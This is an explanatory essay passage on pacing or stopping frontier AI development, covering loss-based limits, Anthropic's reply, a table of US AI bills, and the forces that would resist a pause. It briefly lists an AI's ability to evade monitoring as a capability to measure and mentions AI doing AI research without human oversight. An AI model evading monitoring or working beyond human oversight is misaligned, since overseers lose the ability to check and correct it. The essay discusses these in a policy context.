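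OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Researchers often use a closely related measure, the loss, which also falls as predictions improve. They take both measurements after pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning.

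Anthropic answered four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the later model o3 but scores 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A company could also change a model's loss figure by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

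No company has yet bound itself to such a limit. If companies did agree on one, progress would stop at a series of plateaus, each lasting until the safeguards caught up. Nobody knows how long that would take, and a company that was losing money might be tempted to decide that its safeguards were good enough.

### What governments have done so far

American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but the most far-reaching measures in Congress are still proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of these proposals. A fourth, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest.

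| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
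| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | A federal regulator could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress in September 2026 | Would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development |

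The state laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. None gives a state the power to approve each new model, so the companies themselves have so far made the decisions to hold back frontier models. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Of the four bills, only the Sanders and Casar bill might take away AI abilities that people already use. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) argues that the bill would outlaw current systems. The other three would mainly affect new models.

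In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban could compound the effect of slower growth in computing power, because research by AI is the main hope for keeping up the pace of progress once that growth slows. It is also what many people most want to restrict. Kaplan himself writes that companies must not let AI do this research without human oversight. If growth in computing power slowed around 2030 and the law kept AI out of most AI research, the models could improve very slowly even with billions of satisfied users.

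### Who would push against stopping?

Moon flight and AI can both be stopped by a decision, but Apollo was much easier to stop. Congress only had to end its funding. No other company or country was about to fly the canceled missions, and there were no customers who relied on regular Moon flights and would object to losing them.

A company that stops developing AI loses customers to its rivals. If Anthropic held back its next model and OpenAI released a comparable one, Anthropic would lose revenue and the public would still get a similar model. Other developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and a developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have already copied. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. One company can therefore delay a dangerous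 capability, but probably not for years.

An American law limiting AI development would keep one American company from taking up work that another had stopped, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and the fear of falling behind China is one of the strongest arguments against such a law. An agreement between governments would be more effective. Frontier models need enormous data centers and chips from a single manufacturer, which depends on a single supplier of lithography machines. This bottleneck may slow AI even without an agreement, and it might also make an agreement easier to enforce than it sounds.

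Paying users would fight hardest to keep what they already have. A company that runs its accounts on an AI model would suffer immediately if the government banned that model, but would lose nothing it already has if a better one never appeared. The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land has lasted since 1973, although wealthy passengers would probably have paid to cross the country faster. Few people campaigned for the service because they had never had it. A decision to stop AI is therefore more likely to hold it at its current level than to reverse it, unless users can see a foreign rival selling a better model that they are not allowed to buy.
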